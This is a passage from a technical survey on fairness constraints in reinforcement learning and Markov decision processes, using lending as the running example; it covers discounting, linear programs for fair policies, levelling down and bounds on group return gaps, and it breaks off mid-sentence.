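The term in large brackets is the signed gap over $H$ steps, and its weight is the probability that a customer stays for exactly $H$ steps, so the discounted gap is an average of finite-horizon gaps. If a policy keeps the gap within ε for every horizon, it also keeps the discounted gap within ε for every γ. The reverse isn't true, because large gaps of opposite sign at short and long horizons can offset each other.

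On this reading, a bank can estimate γ from its records. If a tenth of its customers leave each year, γ is 0.9 for yearly steps and $0.9^{1/12}$, or about 0.991, for monthly steps. Using 0.9 for monthly steps would imply that 72 percent of customers leave within a year.

Members of the two groups may leave at different rates. Suppose that in the running example 5 percent of A's members and 10 percent of B's leave at each step, so they stay for 20 and 10 steps on average. Group A's expected total is then 14.4 loans and group B's is 5, a gap of 9.4. If B's members stayed as long as A's, the gap would be 4.4. The other 5 loans are due to B's members leaving sooner. Using a single γ for both groups leaves out this part of the gap. So does normalising each group's return by its own factor, which gives loans per step of membership. Leaving it out makes sense if B's members move away for reasons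 unrelated to the bank, but not if they leave because the bank keeps refusing them.

When refusals cause departures, no constant γ can describe the process. The model then needs an extra state for people who have left, which gives no reward and from which they cannot return, and the probability of entering it has to depend on the bank's decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, by Deng, Sun and colleagues, instead treats departures as missing data. It estimates transition probabilities from the people who remain and applies the constraint to a representative person who stays for the whole episode. A bank whose refusals drove away most of group B could satisfy that constraint if it treated the remaining members well enough.

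### The bank's steps and the borrower's steps

A step of the model may also be much shorter than the time between decisions about the same person. In the lending simulation by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, the population has 1,000 people and an episode lasts 10,000 steps. At each step the simulation draws an applicant at random, with replacement, so each person applies about once every 1,000 steps, or ten times per episode. The learning algorithms use γ = 0.99, which gives a reward 1,000 steps later a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

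Some people return much sooner, which raises the average weight. If $p = 1/1000$ is the chance of being the applicant at any step, the expected weight of a person's next application is

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma} \approx 0.09.$$

Most of this comes from the roughly one person in ten who returns within 100 steps. For the borrower, the discount factor is therefore about 0.09 per application. Raising it to 0.9 would require a γ of about 0.9999 per simulation step.

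Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues evaluate the policies over the whole episode. They count the loans each group receives, calculate the share of creditworthy applicants who get one, and compare the groups' credit scores at the end. Training thus gives almost no weight to most of what the evaluation counts, so a good result over 10,000 steps isn't evidence that the discounted objective took those steps into account. Short-sightedness also matters less in this simulation because profit and credit scores move together. A repayment raises both by 1 and a default lowers both by 1, so both rise on average whenever the chance of repayment exceeds one half. The mismatch would matter more in a simulation where profitable loans often harmed borrowers.

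### Letting the discount factor approach 1

As γ approaches 1, the normalised return of a fixed policy approaches the long-run average reward,

$$g_z(\pi) = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r(z,x_t,a_t)\right],$$

at least when the number of states is finite. In the running example, the gap between the groups' averages is 0.25. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026), which concerns medical treatment, describes maximising this average as finding a policy and a distribution of people over states that remain in equilibrium. Parity in average reward likewise compares the groups after they have settled down, and how they got there has no effect on the result.

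*Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) separates these two parts. It splits the total reward over $T$ steps into a part that accumulates at the long-run rate and a part that stays bounded however large $T$ becomes. Discounted returns have a similar expansion, which Lamond and Puterman proved in 1989:

$$J_z(\pi) = \frac{g_z(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + b_z(\pi) + (\text{terms that vanish as } \gamma \to 1).$$

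The term $b_z$ reflects where the group starts and how quickly it settles. In the example where both groups have group A's transition probabilities and differ only in their starting states, the averages $g_z$ are equal and the values of $b_z$ differ by 2.5. In the original running example, the gap is approximately $0.25/(1-\gamma) - 0.625$ for $\gamma$ near 1. A regulator concerned about both lasting and temporary disadvantage could set one tolerance for the difference in $g_z$ and, where that difference is zero, another for the difference in $b_z$.

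Most work on fairness with average rewards has used a criterion other than parity. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) maximises a generalised Gini welfare function, a weighted sum of users' returns with larger weights for worse-off users. With two users and weights of 5/9 and 4/9, returns of 4 and 4 give a welfare of 4, while returns of 2 and 6 give 3.78. Lowering the better-off user's return without helping the other can restore parity, but it never increases this welfare.

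Siddique and colleagues show that with discounting, the best policy can depend on the starting state, so a policy that is optimal from the initial state may no longer be optimal from a state it reaches later. With average rewards, this problem disappears if the process can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good.

Parity in returns has a similar problem when a regulator repeats the calculation. If A receives a loan at step 0 and B receives one at step 10 in compensation, a calculation that starts at step 10 omits A's loan and shows an unexplained advantage for B. In the running example, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 2, the lender passes at the start. Ten steps later, the groups have drifted apart and the lender fails under the same policy, because the gap from that point on is 2.50.

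Since discounted problems are usually easier to learn, Siddique and colleagues also ask how much average welfare one loses by solving the discounted problem instead. Their bound on the loss is the sum of two terms, one for each optimal policy, multiplied by the size of the rewards. Each term has the form

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\sigma}{\gamma-(1-\gamma)\sigma},$$

where σ is larger the more slowly the process settles. For group A's transition probabilities in the running example, σ is 2.5 and the term is 0.026 at γ = 0.99. For group B, which settles more slowly, σ is 5 and the term is 0.053. At γ = 0.9, group B's term is 1.25, which tells us nothing when rewards can't exceed 1.

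Siddique and colleagues tested this with a simulated traffic light, treating the four roads at a junction as the users. One of their algorithms achieved very similar welfare with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, and they concluded that 0.99 is enough except in difficult problems. Lending may be one of these, since a damaged credit record probably takes far more steps to recover than a queue of cars takes to clear.

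Later work has extended the welfare approach. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training fair policies for many weightings of the users' objectives. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the welfare of expected returns doesn't decompose into rewards for single steps. The return gap is simpler in this respect because, before one takes the absolute value, it is the discounted sum of the $\delta_t$.

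### The objection that discounting shrinks late harm

The criterion lets a bank exclude a group permanently from step 29 onward. How serious this problem is depends on why the criterion discounts later steps. If γ = 0.9 because a tenth of customers leave at each step, fewer than 5 percent of the original customers remain at step 29, and the small weight on later steps reflects how few are left. If γ is below 1 only because the learning algorithm requires it, all the original customers may remain, and the small weight is not justified in this way.

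Less extreme policies have the same weakness. Suppose the lender in the running example keeps its rule for group A but now approves a fixed share of group B's applicants with poor credit. Assume also that these extra loans don't affect anyone's credit. The table gives the smallest share that brings the normalised gap down to 0.05. Negative gaps favour B.

| Criterion | Share of B's poor-credit applicants approved | Gap at step 0 | Gap in the long run |
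|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 29% | −0.146 | 0.104 |
| γ = 0.99 | 39% | −0.194 | 0.056 |
| Long-run average | 40% | −0.200 | 0.050 |

At γ = 0.9, a brief early advantage for B offsets a permanent advantage for A that is twice the tolerance. Raising γ to 0.99 removes most of this effect, and in this example the long-run average removes all of it. But the average gives early steps too little weight. A gap that lasts 1,000 steps and then closes doesn't change it, even though 1,000 steps may be longer than anyone's working life.

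The stepwise constraint of Deng and colleagues avoids both problems but is hard to satisfy. With a tolerance of 0.05 per step, the lender may approve at most 10 percent of B's poor-credit applicants at step 0, when the groups are still equal, but must eventually approve at least 40 percent of them. No fixed share meets both conditions, so the lender must change its rule over time or treat group A differently. The earlier result that stationary policies are enough doesn't apply here, because it preserves only discounted totals, not the gap at each step.

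Deng and colleagues suggest extending their constraint to an infinite horizon by multiplying the gap at step $h$ by $\gamma^h$ before comparing it with a tolerance $\hat c_h$, but they leave the analysis to future work. If $\hat c_h$ stays at 0.05, the permitted gap grows as $0.05/\gamma^h$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it exceeds 1 from step 29 onwards, so the constraint no longer excludes anything. The constraint controls late harm only if $\hat c_h$ shrinks as fast as $\gamma^h$, which is equivalent to not discounting the constraint.

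A compromise is to add up the sizes of the gaps, so that opposite gaps don't cancel. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yin, Raab and colleagues, limits the undiscounted sum of a non-negative disparity over $H$ steps. For demographic parity, its example is the squared difference in acceptance rates. A loan to A at step 0 and a loan to B at step 10 then give a total of 2 instead of 0. But squaring gives small gaps less weight, so a gap of 0.1 at each of 100 steps counts only as much as a single step in which one group is always accepted and the other never is.

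Yin and colleagues also give a reason not to require parity at every moment. A policy that pursues equal acceptance rates in the short term can widen the underlying differences between groups, so that keeping the rates equal takes ever larger interventions. A limit on the total disparity over time allows a gap now to reach a better equilibrium later.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, remove timing from the criterion. They compare how much each group's qualifications improve, using a measure of gain that adds up across steps, so the total depends only on where people start and finish. If A's credit scores rise by 100 points at step 0 and B's rise by the same amount at step 50, the two gains are equal, but discounting them at γ = 0.99 would produce a gap of 39.5 points. Equal gains preserve any initial gap between the groups, whereas Jabbari and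 Wang's limit on the gap in mean scores requires the decision-maker to invest in the group with the lower average.

### Checking several discount factors

A regulator who is unsure about γ could test the same policy at several values. For exact parity, this is equivalent to checking every step. Fix a policy and let

$$f(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta_t \gamma^t.$$

Because rewards are bounded, this power series converges for every γ below 1. If a power series is zero throughout an interval inside its range of convergence, all its coefficients are zero. So if the return gap is zero for every γ in an interval, however short, then $\delta_t = 0$ at every step. This result requires the same policy for every γ in the interval, since a bank that could choose a new policy for each γ could close each gap in a different way.

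With finitely many states and a stationary policy, it is enough to test the gap at a finite number of discount factors. If each group has $n$ states, $f$ is a ratio of two polynomials whose numerator has degree at most $2n-1$. Unless the numerator is identically zero, it can vanish at no more than $2n-1$ values of γ, so a zero gap at $2n$ different values implies a zero gap at every step. For the two-state running example, four discount factors are enough. A single value is not enough. Compensating B with 2.87 loans at step 10 closes the gap at γ = 0.9 but leaves a gap of 1.59 in B's favour at γ = 0.99.

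This equivalence no longer holds once the criterion allows a tolerance. If a bank lends only to A at even steps and only to B at odd steps, the normalised gap is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The gap is 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. With a tolerance of 0.06, the bank therefore passes at every γ from 0.9 upwards, even though it excludes one group completely at every step.

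## Checking that parity is possible and computing the best fair policy

Once a regulator has fixed γ and ε, the lender has to find out whether any policy passes and, if so, which one earns the most. If the lender knows the transition probabilities and rewards, it can do both with linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Computers can solve large linear programs. Returns, gaps and tolerances are on the normalised scale unless stated otherwise.

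### When no policy satisfies parity

The lender can't close some gaps, as in Chi and colleagues' example where nobody ever leaves their starting state. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the later version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, prove that parity can be impossible and that it can require a randomized policy. In their example, γ is 0.5. Members of the majority get a reward of 0 at step 0 and 1 at every later step, whatever action is taken, so their return is 0.5. Members of the minority also get 0 at step 0, but the action at that step determines whether they get 0 or 2 at every later step. Their return is therefore 0 or 1, and the gap is 0.5 either way.

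Choosing the action at step 0 by coin toss gives the minority an expected return of 0.5 and closes the gap, although half its members then get a reward of 2 at every later step and the other half get 0. If both actions lead to a reward of 0, every policy, including the coin toss, has a gap of 0.5.

There is a simple general test if the policy may treat groups differently. Let $m_z$ and $M_z$ be the lowest and highest returns that any policy can give group $z$. Each comes from solving an ordinary MDP for that group alone. By choosing at random between the two extreme policies at the start, the lender can also give the group any return in between. Each person's process runs independently, so the lender can set one group's return without affecting another's. The smallest possible gap is therefore

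$$\max\!\Big(0,\; \max_z m_z - \min_z M_z\Big).$$

In the coin-toss example, the majority's range is the single point 0.5 and the minority's range is 0 to 1, so the smallest gap is 0. When both actions lead to nothing, the minority's range is only the point 0, so the smallest gap is 0.5.

Parity is always possible when the people's reward depends only on the action, as it does when $r$ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Wen and colleagues prove this with a policy whose action probabilities are the same in every state. Everyone then has the same expected reward at every step, so the gap is zero for any dynamics, starting states and discount factor. Wen and colleagues use this policy only when the reward depends on the action alone, although Satija and colleagues criticise the paper for assuming that a uniformly random policy is fair, "which is not true in general".

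Whether parity is possible can therefore depend on how people's reward is defined. Suppose loans in the running example have no effect on anyone's credit. If $r$ counts loans, the lender can close the gap by approving everyone. If $r$ is 1 for each step in good credit, the lender cannot affect it, and the gap is 0.196 under every policy when γ = 0.9. Good credit may be a better measure of how people are doing, but a regulator who uses it can no longer be sure that a fair policy exists.

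### The linear program

Searching directly over the probabilities $\pi(a \mid z,x)$ is awkward because a decision changes which states people reach later, so returns are not linear in these probabilities. They are linear in the discounted visitation distributions $\lambda_z(x,a)$, the shares of discounted time that group $z$ spends in each state and action. The program therefore has one variable for each group, state and action. With $p_z$ as group $z$'s share of the population, it is

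$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\quad & \sum_z p_z \sum_{x,a} \lambda_z(x,a)\, l(z,x,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \lambda_z(x',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_z(x') + \gamma \sum_{x,a} \lambda_z(x,a)\,P_z(x' \mid x,a) \quad \text{for all } z, x', \\
& \Big|\sum_{x,a} \lambda_i(x,a)\, r(i,x,a) - \sum_{x,a} \lambda_j(x,a)\, r(j,x,a)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i, j.
\end{aligned}$$

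The objective is the lender's normalised return. The equations below it, called flow constraints, restate the earlier balance equation for the time spent in each state. They ensure that some policy could produce these shares of time. In the running example with γ = 0.9, group A spends 0.696 of its discounted time in good credit, of which 0.050 comes from people starting there and 0.646 from people arriving or staying. Adding up a group's flow constraints shows that its shares sum to 1, so the program needs no separate constraint for that.

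The last line is the parity condition, which is equivalent to two linear constraints for each pair of groups. With many groups, it is simpler to add one variable $u$ and require every group's return to lie between $u$ and $u + \varepsilon$.

The same division that gave the equivalent stationary policy earlier converts the solution into a policy. The probability of an action in a state is the fraction of the time in that state spent taking that action. If members of a group never reach a state, any action will do there. Wen and colleagues prove that this method finds the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the constraints have no solution, parity is impossible at that tolerance.

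With two groups, some optimal fair policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. The general result on constrained MDPs allows two extra actions, one for each side of the parity constraint, but only one is needed. When ε is positive, the difference in returns can't equal both ε and −ε, and when ε is zero, the two sides become a single equation.

The program assumes that the lender may use group membership. A rule that treats both groups alike in the same state must satisfy

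$$\frac{\lambda_A(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda_A(x,a')} = \frac{\lambda_B(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda_B(x,a')},$$

and this condition is not linear in the variables. A lender whom the law forbids to use separate rules therefore has a harder problem, although a policy with the same probabilities in every state remains available when $r$ depends only on the action.

Competition for limited places also makes the problem harder. Wen and colleagues extend the program to decisions about $k$ people at once, such as a portfolio of loans, by making the state a list of all $k$ people's states. The number of states then grows exponentially with $k$, so if each person can be in any of 20 states, a batch of ten people has $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion. If the limit on places only has to hold on average, the original program can handle it with one more linear constraint.

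### The finite-horizon program

Satija and colleagues solve the finite-horizon problem in the same way, but their program has a separate set of variables for each step. Let $\lambda_{z,t}(x,a)$ be the probability that a member of group $z$ is in state $x$ and receives action $a$ at step $t$. The flow constraints are

$$\sum_a \lambda_{z,0}(x,a) = \mu_z(x), \qquad \sum_a \lambda_{z,t+1}(x',a) = \sum_{x,a} \lambda_{z,t}(x,a)\, P_{z,t}(x' \mid x,a).$$

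Each group's return is the sum of $\lambda_{z,t}(x,a)\,r_t(z,x,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and the parity constraint again limits the differences between these sums.

With two groups, 1,000 states, two actions and 100 steps, this program has 400,000 variables, while the discounted one has 4,000. The larger program can handle rewards and transition probabilities that change over time. It also produces a separate rule for each step, and the best rule usually changes from step to step even if the rewards and probabilities don't. For example, a loan that benefits the bank by improving the borrower's credit is worth less to the bank when few steps remain.

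If the rewards and transition probabilities stay constant and the process never ends, the discounted flow constraints follow from the stepwise ones. Multiplying the constraint for step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and summing over all steps combines the $\lambda_{z,t}$ into $\lambda_z$. The sum loses the timing of rewards, but the discounted criterion depends on timing only through the weights, which are already included.

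### Groups with different dynamics

Neither linear program becomes harder when the groups' dynamics differ. The probabilities $P_z$ appear only in the flow constraints, which together are those of the single large MDP described earlier, whose states include the group. Standard methods for constrained MDPs therefore apply without change.

Wen and colleagues define the problem with transition probabilities that both groups share, but their program doesn't use this assumption. It uses transitions between full states, which include the group, and the derivation of the parity constraint requires only that nobody changes group. Their coin-toss example violates the definition, because the same action in the same non-group state $x$ affects majority and minority members differently. Giving the two groups separate sets of states satisfies the definition, and the same relabelling works for any model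 with group-specific dynamics.

The assumption that nobody changes group is harder to drop. If the groups were income brackets, for example, people could move between them. The lender could record each person's starting bracket as a permanent label and define parity between labels, but the policy might then treat two people with the same income differently because they started in different brackets.

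### Why parity doesn't fit the value-function program

An MDP also has a second linear program, whose variables are values instead of shares of time. For a single group and unnormalised returns, it is

$$\min_V \sum_x \mu(x)\,V(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x) \ge r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x') \quad \text{for all } x, a.$$

The constraints allow any $V$ that is high enough, and minimising lowers it to the value of the best policy. Chi and colleagues use one reward for both the objective and parity. They combine the programs for two groups and require $\sum_x \mu_0(x) V_0(x)$ and $\sum_x \mu_1(x) V_1(x)$ to differ by at most ε. This is unsound because $V$ no longer has to be the value of any policy. Adding a positive constant $k$ to all of a group's values keeps them feasible, since the left side of each constraint rises by $k$ and the right side by only $\gamma k$.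 The program can therefore satisfy parity by inflating the worse-off group's values until the two sums are within ε of each other.

With the two states that nobody leaves, group 0's true return is $c$ and group 1's is 0. For ε = 0, the program raises group 1's value to $c$, so its solution appears to satisfy parity, although the true gap is $c$ under every policy. If the groups are of equal size, the average value also rises from $c/2$ to $c$. Adding a constraint can never raise the best achievable return, so this increase is enough to show the error.

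Chi and colleagues use this program to derive a condition that is supposed to guarantee that the optimal policies satisfy parity. The condition involves non-negative multipliers $y_0(x,a)$, $y_1(x,a)$, $b_0$ and $b_1$. Writing $F_z(x) = \sum_a y_z(x,a) - \gamma \sum_{x',a} P_z(x \mid x',a)\,y_z(x',a)$, it requires some state $x$ where

$$F_0(x) > (b_0-b_1)\,\mu_0(x), \qquad F_1(x) > (b_1-b_0)\,\mu_1(x), \qquad \sum_{x,a}\big(y_0 r_0 + y_1 r_1\big) \le (b_0+b_1)\,\varepsilon.$$

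The wording leaves it unclear whether this must hold for all multipliers or only for some. If it must hold for all, the first inequality becomes 0 > 0 when every multiplier is zero, so no pair of MDPs meets the condition and the result is vacuous. If it only has to hold for some, the result is false. In the example with two permanent states, let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be 1 for one action in the zero-reward state and 0 everywhere else, with $b_0 = b_1 = 0$. At that state, the first two inequalities become $1-\gamma > 0$, and the third becomes $0 \le 0$. All three hold, even with ε = 0, but the gap is still $c$.

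The proof has two mistakes. First, it treats a solution of the value constraints as evidence of parity, but for any two MDPs, setting every value to $R/(1-\gamma)$ satisfies those constraints with a gap of zero. Second, it negates "all of these conditions hold" and concludes that every condition fails, when it follows only that at least one fails. These mistakes don't affect the paper's algorithms, which are based on a separate bound on the gap. One can check whether parity is possible by using the visitation program or comparing the ranges of returns.

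### A worked example and levelling down

Suppose that two groups are equally large, applicants never change and the tolerance is 0.1. At each step, accepting a member of A earns the lender 0.5 and accepting a member of B loses 0.2. Each group has only one state, so the flow constraints merely require each group's shares of acceptance and refusal to add up to 1, and γ drops out. If $a$ and $b$ are the acceptance probabilities for A and B, the program is

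$$\max \; \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5a - 0.2b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a-b| \le 0.1, \quad 0 \le a,b \le 1.$$

Without parity, the lender would accept everyone in A and nobody in B, and earn 0.25 per applicant per step. With parity, raising both acceptance probabilities together earns 0.5 for every 0.2 it loses, so the lender accepts everyone in A and accepts B with probability 0.9. Its profit falls to 0.16. The lender doesn't need to randomise, because the decision recurs. When γ = 0.9, step 0 has a normalised weight of exactly 0.1, so refusing all of B at step 0 and accepting all of B from then on gives the same returns. In the coin-toss example, the decision comes only once, so the lender can't avoid randomising this way.

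If the loss on B is 0.8, raising both probabilities together loses money. The best fair policy then accepts A with probability 0.1 and never accepts B, for a profit of 0.025. Members of A lose nine tenths of their loans without any gain to B. This is levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. With a tolerance of zero, the lender would refuse everyone.

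| Loss on B | A accepted | B accepted | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, no parity constraint | 100% | 0% | 0.250 |
| 0.2, tolerance 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 0.160 |
| 0.8, tolerance 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0.025 |

We can predict which of these will happen by replacing the parity constraint with a penalty of $\nu$ per unit of gap. If A is the better-off group, the lender acts as if each loan to A carried a tax of $\nu/p_A$ and each loan to B a subsidy of $\nu/p_B$. When the groups are the same size, the tax and the subsidy are equal. If the loss on B is 0.2, a subsidy of 0.2 makes the lender indifferent about lending to B, and the matching tax still leaves a profit on A. If the loss is 0.8, a tax of 0.5 wipes out the profit on A before the subsidy is large enough to make lending to B worthwhile.

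Group sizes matter because the tax is spread over A and the subsidy over B. If A is 80 percent of the population, the subsidy is four times the tax. The lender then does best by accepting all of A and 90 percent of B, even with a loss of 0.8 on each B loan. Levelling down is therefore a greater risk when the disadvantaged group is large.

Real applicants vary more than this, and the lender usually changes some decisions in both groups. If its decisions don't affect anyone's later credit, it refuses members of A whose expected profit is smaller than the tax and accepts members of B whose expected loss is smaller than the subsidy. Some members of A are therefore refused loans they would otherwise have received, even when most of the changed decisions are new loans to B.

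One more constraint in the linear program can rule out levelling down by keeping A's return at or above its level without parity. In the example with a loss of 0.8, the lender must then accept all of A and 90 percent of B, and it loses 0.11 per applicant per step. A public lender might accept that loss, but a private bank free to leave the market probably would not.

### A loan simulation

Wen and colleagues tested the cost of parity in a richer lending model. The bank's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying is a beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A repayment adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. With α = 8 and β = 2, a repayment raises the estimated chance from 0.80 to 0.82, and a default lowers it to 0.73. A refusal adds a fixed amount to β, on the assumption that being denied credit makes later loans harder to repay. The bank maximises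 expected profit minus a penalty for risk, and an applicant's reward for getting a loan is 1.

Wen and colleagues based the starting distributions on American credit scores, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. They gave the minority shorter credit histories to reflect the bank having less data on them. The parameters α and β can grow without limit, so the linear program doesn't apply directly. Instead, they used a search that draws many candidate policies at random, simulates each one and shifts later draws towards the most profitable candidates that satisfy parity. If too few satisfy it, the search shifts towards those closest to parity. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, and it estimates returns from simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps.

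The tolerance was 0.1. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Lender's reward | Return gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no parity constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity constraint that ignores dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity constraint that models dynamics | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same probabilities in every state | 10.00 | 0 |

The race-blind policy is also the most profitable, because α and β already contain everything the bank knows about repayment, but it has a gap of 0.42. The policy that ignores dynamics equalises approval rates for people in their starting states, as a single-decision method would. Repayments, defaults and refusals then change people's states, and the gap over time exceeds the tolerance by 40 percent. Modelling these changes brings the gap down to the tolerance and lowers the bank's reward by only another 0.01.

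Wen and colleagues also tried equal opportunity, which compares only applicants whose true chance of repaying is above some threshold. By this measure, the race-blind policy had a gap of 0.37, the policy that ignored dynamics had a gap of 0.11, and the policy that modelled them had a gap of 0.10. All three earned about 10.43, so equal opportunity barely reduced the bank's return, and ignoring dynamics did much less harm than under demographic parity.

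These costs depend on parameters that Wen and colleagues picked by hand, such as the effect of a refusal, and estimating them would require data that follow people over time. A larger penalty for refusals would probably make modelling dynamics more important. The bank's reward and the gap also don't show how much levelling down took place, since the bank could reach a gap of 0.10 by lending more to minority applicants, less to white applicants, or both.

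## Bounding the gap from differences in starting points, rewards and dynamics

Calculating a return gap exactly requires both groups' full transition probabilities, which a regulator rarely has. It may know only that the groups' recovery rates from poor credit differ by at most 20 percentage points. Even rough knowledge like this helps to bound the gap, because groups that start in similar states, receive similar rewards and move between states in similar ways can't have very different returns. From here on, returns and gaps are unnormalised unless stated otherwise.

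Without any such knowledge, we can bound the gap only by $R/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible group return. In the running example with γ = 0.9, this bound is 10 and the true gap is 1.957. Any bound above 10 is therefore useless in this example, and to prove that the lender passes, a bound must also be below the tolerance.

### The standard bound

Fix a policy. Averaging over its actions in state $x$ gives each group an expected reward $r_z(x)$ and transition probabilities $P_z(x' \mid x)$. Three numbers measure how much the groups differ:

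$$\|\mu_0-\mu_1\| = \sum_x |\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)|, \qquad \delta_r = \max_x |r_0(x)-r_1(x)|, \qquad \delta_P = \max_x \sum_{x'} |P_0(x' \mid x)-P_1(x' \mid x)|.$$

The first and last use the L1 distance, which runs from 0 to 2. Half of this distance is the share of people one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the running example, the groups start alike and receive the same rewards. Their dynamics differ only in the poor-credit state, where the chance of recovery is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The chances of recovering and of not recovering therefore each differ by 0.2, so $\delta_P = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$.

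The standard bound is

$$|J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|\,R}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta_P\,R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To prove it, split the gap as before into a part due to starting states and a part due to different prospects in the same state:

$$J_0-J_1 = \sum_x \big[\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)\big]V_0(x) + \sum_x \mu_1(x)\big[V_0(x)-V_1(x)\big].$$

Since $\mu_0-\mu_1$ sums to zero, subtracting the same constant from every value of $V_0$ leaves the first sum unchanged. The values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so subtracting the midpoint leaves none larger in size than $R/(2(1-\gamma))$. This gives the first term of the bound. For the second sum, the value equations of the two groups imply

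$$V_0(x)-V_1(x) = r_0(x)-r_1(x) + \gamma\sum_{x'}\big[P_0(x' \mid x)-P_1(x' \mid x)\big]V_0(x') + \gamma\sum_{x'}P_1(x' \mid x)\big[V_0(x')-V_1(x')\big].$$

Let $D$ be the largest value of $|V_0(x)-V_1(x)|$. The reward difference is at most $\delta_r$. The same midpoint argument bounds the part with $P_0-P_1$ by $\gamma\delta_P R/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the last part is at most $\gamma D$. Solving $D \le \delta_r + \gamma\delta_P R/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$ for $D$ gives the other two terms.

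In reinforcement learning these two terms make up the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits the error in a policy's estimated value when the estimate comes from an imperfect model of the environment. Comparing groups requires no new mathematics, because the second group simply takes the place of the imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also prove a version for $H$ undiscounted steps. With rewards up to $R$ and different starting distributions, it becomes

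$$|J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|\,R\,H}{2} + \delta_r H + \frac{\delta_P\,R\,H(H-1)}{4}.$$

Only the last term grows with the square of the horizon. A difference in rewards costs a person at most $\delta_r$ at each step. A difference in dynamics has lasting consequences: at each step it can send a share $\delta_P/2$ of one group to worse states, and these people can then lose up to $R$ at every remaining step. After step $t$ there are $H-1-t$ steps left, so the total loss is at most

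$$\frac{\delta_P}{2}\,R\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-1-t) = \frac{\delta_P\,R\,H(H-1)}{4}.$$

A difference in starting states can also cost $R$ at every step, but it arises only once, so its term grows linearly.

With $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, the discounted dynamics term is $\delta_P R N(N-1)/2$, exactly twice the finite-horizon term with $H = N$. If γ is interpreted as the chance of continuing, the factor of two arises because some customers stay much longer than the average of $N$ steps, and the loss grows with the square of the length of stay.

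For the running example, the standard bound is $0.9 \cdot 0.4/(2 \cdot 0.01) = 18$, which is above the trivial bound of 10. Over ten undiscounted steps, the standard bound is 9, the trivial bound is 10, and the true gap is 1.88. When the groups differ only in dynamics, the discounted bound is worse than the trivial bound whenever $\delta_P$ exceeds $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. This threshold is 0.22 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. In the latter case, a difference of little more than one percentage point in transition probabilities is enough to make the discounted bound worse than the trivial one.

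### Counting displaced people once

The standard bound can exceed the trivial one because its proof counts the same people repeatedly. With $\delta_P = 0.4$ it displaces another 20 percent of the group at every step, so by the fifth step it has displaced everyone, and it keeps going. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the probability that the two distributions still have in common. At least $1-\delta_P/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after five steps at least $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, remains. Their argument extends easily to groups with different starting distributions, where it gives

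$$|J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{(R-\delta_r)\big(1-\tfrac12\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|\big)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta_P/2)}.$$

This bound never exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$. In the running example it is $10 - 1/0.28 = 6.43$.

Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the best possible for given $\delta_r$ and $\delta_P$, by constructing two processes that reach it. In lending terms, everyone starts in good credit, which members of A always keep and members of B lose with probability 0.2 at each step and never recover. A's return is 10 and B's is 3.57, so the gap equals the bound of 6.43. A regulator who knows only that $\delta_P = 0.4$ can't rule out this case.

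The horizon dependence of such bounds is tight only when the differences are small, although *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that it is already tight and a sharper analysis won't help. At γ = 0.9 and $\delta_P = 0.01$, the standard bound is 0.45 and Lobel and Parr's is 0.43, but at $\delta_P = 0.4$ the bounds are 18 and 6.43.

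### People who recover

The worst case depends on permanent losses. In the running example people in poor credit can recover and people in good credit can lose it, so where someone is now matters less and less as time passes. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how quickly this happens. For group $z$ it is

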